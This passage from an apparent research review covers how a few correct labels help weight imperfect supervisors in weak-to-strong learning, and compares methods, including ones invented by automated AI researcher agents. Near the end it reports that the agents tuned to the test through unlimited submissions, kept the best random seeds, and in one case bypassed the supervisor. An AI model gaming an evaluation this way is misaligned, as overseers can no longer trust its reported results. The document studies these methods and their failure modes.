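### What a few correct labels can settle

Having several supervisors does not remove the need for correct labels. The earlier example of two indistinguishable situations, which Li and Cai construct in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, shows why. Call the situations world A and world B. Each item has three hidden features, u, z and v, and each is +1 or −1 at random. The student can represent u and z but not v. The two supervisors give every item these scores:

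supervisor 1 = 2u + z + v

supervisor 2 = −2u + z − v

In world A the true score is u/2 + v, and in world B it is −(u/2 + v).

| Average squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

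Learning from supervisor 1 worsens results in world A and improves them in world B. One correct label would be enough to tell which world is real, because the two worlds' true scores are always opposite.

Both supervisors also mistakenly add z, which is not part of the true score in either world. If we subtract one supervisor's scores from the other's, z cancels, so it does not affect their disagreements. Any weighted average of the two with weights that add up to 1 still contains all of z. With the best weights, the student's error is 2, of which 1 comes from z and 1 from v, which the student cannot represent.

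If z stood for a preference for long answers, choosing the right mix of supervisors would not change that preference. Someone would have to use correct labels to estimate the preference and subtract it. Li and Cai do not analyse methods that correct the chosen student in this way.

For the choice of weights, they do work out how many correct labels are enough. Let the regret be the student's extra squared error compared with the best possible weights. Then

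expected regret ≤ v₀² × d ÷ n

where n is the number of correct labels and v₀² limits the average square of what remains to be explained in those labels. The number d measures how many differences between the candidate students are still unresolved. It is never more than the number of supervisors minus one, however many features the student has.

With five supervisors, d is at most 4. If the true scores lie between −1 and 1, 80 correct labels keep expected regret at or below 0.05. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce d, but developers rarely know this about language models. As elsewhere in the paper, the result is limited to linear students and squared error.

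The correct labels also have to cover the items where the supervisors fail. If errors affect the longest 20% of answers, 20 random checks have only about a 1% chance of missing them all, but if they affect one answer in 200, even 200 random checks have a 37% chance of missing them all. Checking unusual items, or items on which the student strongly disagrees with its supervisor, should find such errors sooner.

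Correct labels can help less if the developer simply adds them to the supervisor's labels. In Xu and colleagues' medical experiment, a student trained on 5,000 expert labels and 50,000 biased ones did worse than one trained on the expert labels alone. A small trusted set may be more useful for testing a supervisor or estimating its mistakes than as extra training data.

### Methods found by automated researchers

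The highest PGR on chat preferences came from methods that AI agents invented. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods, one of which trained the student to write critiques that would help its supervisor judge better. Wen and colleagues gave the same problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran their own experiments, shared their findings and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

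Wen and colleagues used an ordinary small model as the supervisor and report no tests with constructed or deliberately biased errors. How the methods work gives some idea of what would happen under the length rule.

| Method | PGR | Which labels it trusts | Likely result under the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 0.93 | Those that match a truth-like pattern in the student's activations | Depends on whether the pattern tracks truth or something else |
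| Error model | 0.78 | Those that fit the student's opinion and the supervisor's estimated reliability | Misses the rule unless it shows in the measured features |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Those that the student's internal representation predicts well | Keeps many of the errors |
| Confident items first | 0.68 | Those the supervisor is sure of, before training on the rest | Fails if the supervisor is sure of its errors |
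| Learnability | 0.62 | Those that the student fits better as training goes on | Keeps many of the errors |

Two of these methods treat predictable labels as good. That is sensible when errors are random, because a student cannot predict them. But systematic errors are predictable, so both methods could discard random errors and keep systematic ones.

Some of the methods show the student each pair of replies in both orders, and the consistency search rewards it for choosing the same reply each time. This should counter one real bias, a preference for whichever reply comes first. It doesn't protect against a preference for longer replies, because swapping the order doesn't change which reply is longer.

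The methods also varied in how well they carried over to new data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were less accurate on code.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method works. The agents could submit predictions without limit, so they partly tuned their methods to the test. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. On mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor and told the student to pick the most common answer. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, and results on new datasets suggest that much of the improvement was real.

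### Methods and results compared

| Method | What has to be true | Errors in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | The student is confident in the truth before it learns the errors | Ordinary and constructed | Median PGR up from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at best, but almost no gain with the supervisor's opinion in the prompt |
| High-confidence retraining | The student's most confident items have correct labels | Biased image classifiers | Higher accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons |
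| Trust functions | The supervisor errs in similar ways on a dataset with known answers | Ordinary | Often as good as true labels |
| Easy items with correct labels | What the student learns carries over to hard items | None | Gains on somewhat harder chess puzzles, none on the hardest |
| Error model | The student's prior or checked answers can separate truth from bias | Ordinary | PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 |
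| A few correct labels to weight supervisors | The labels cover the supervisors' blind spots | Simulated | Regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but shared errors remain |
| Best method from the automated researchers | The new task resembles the one used in the search | Ordinary | PGR of 0.97 on chat, 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code |
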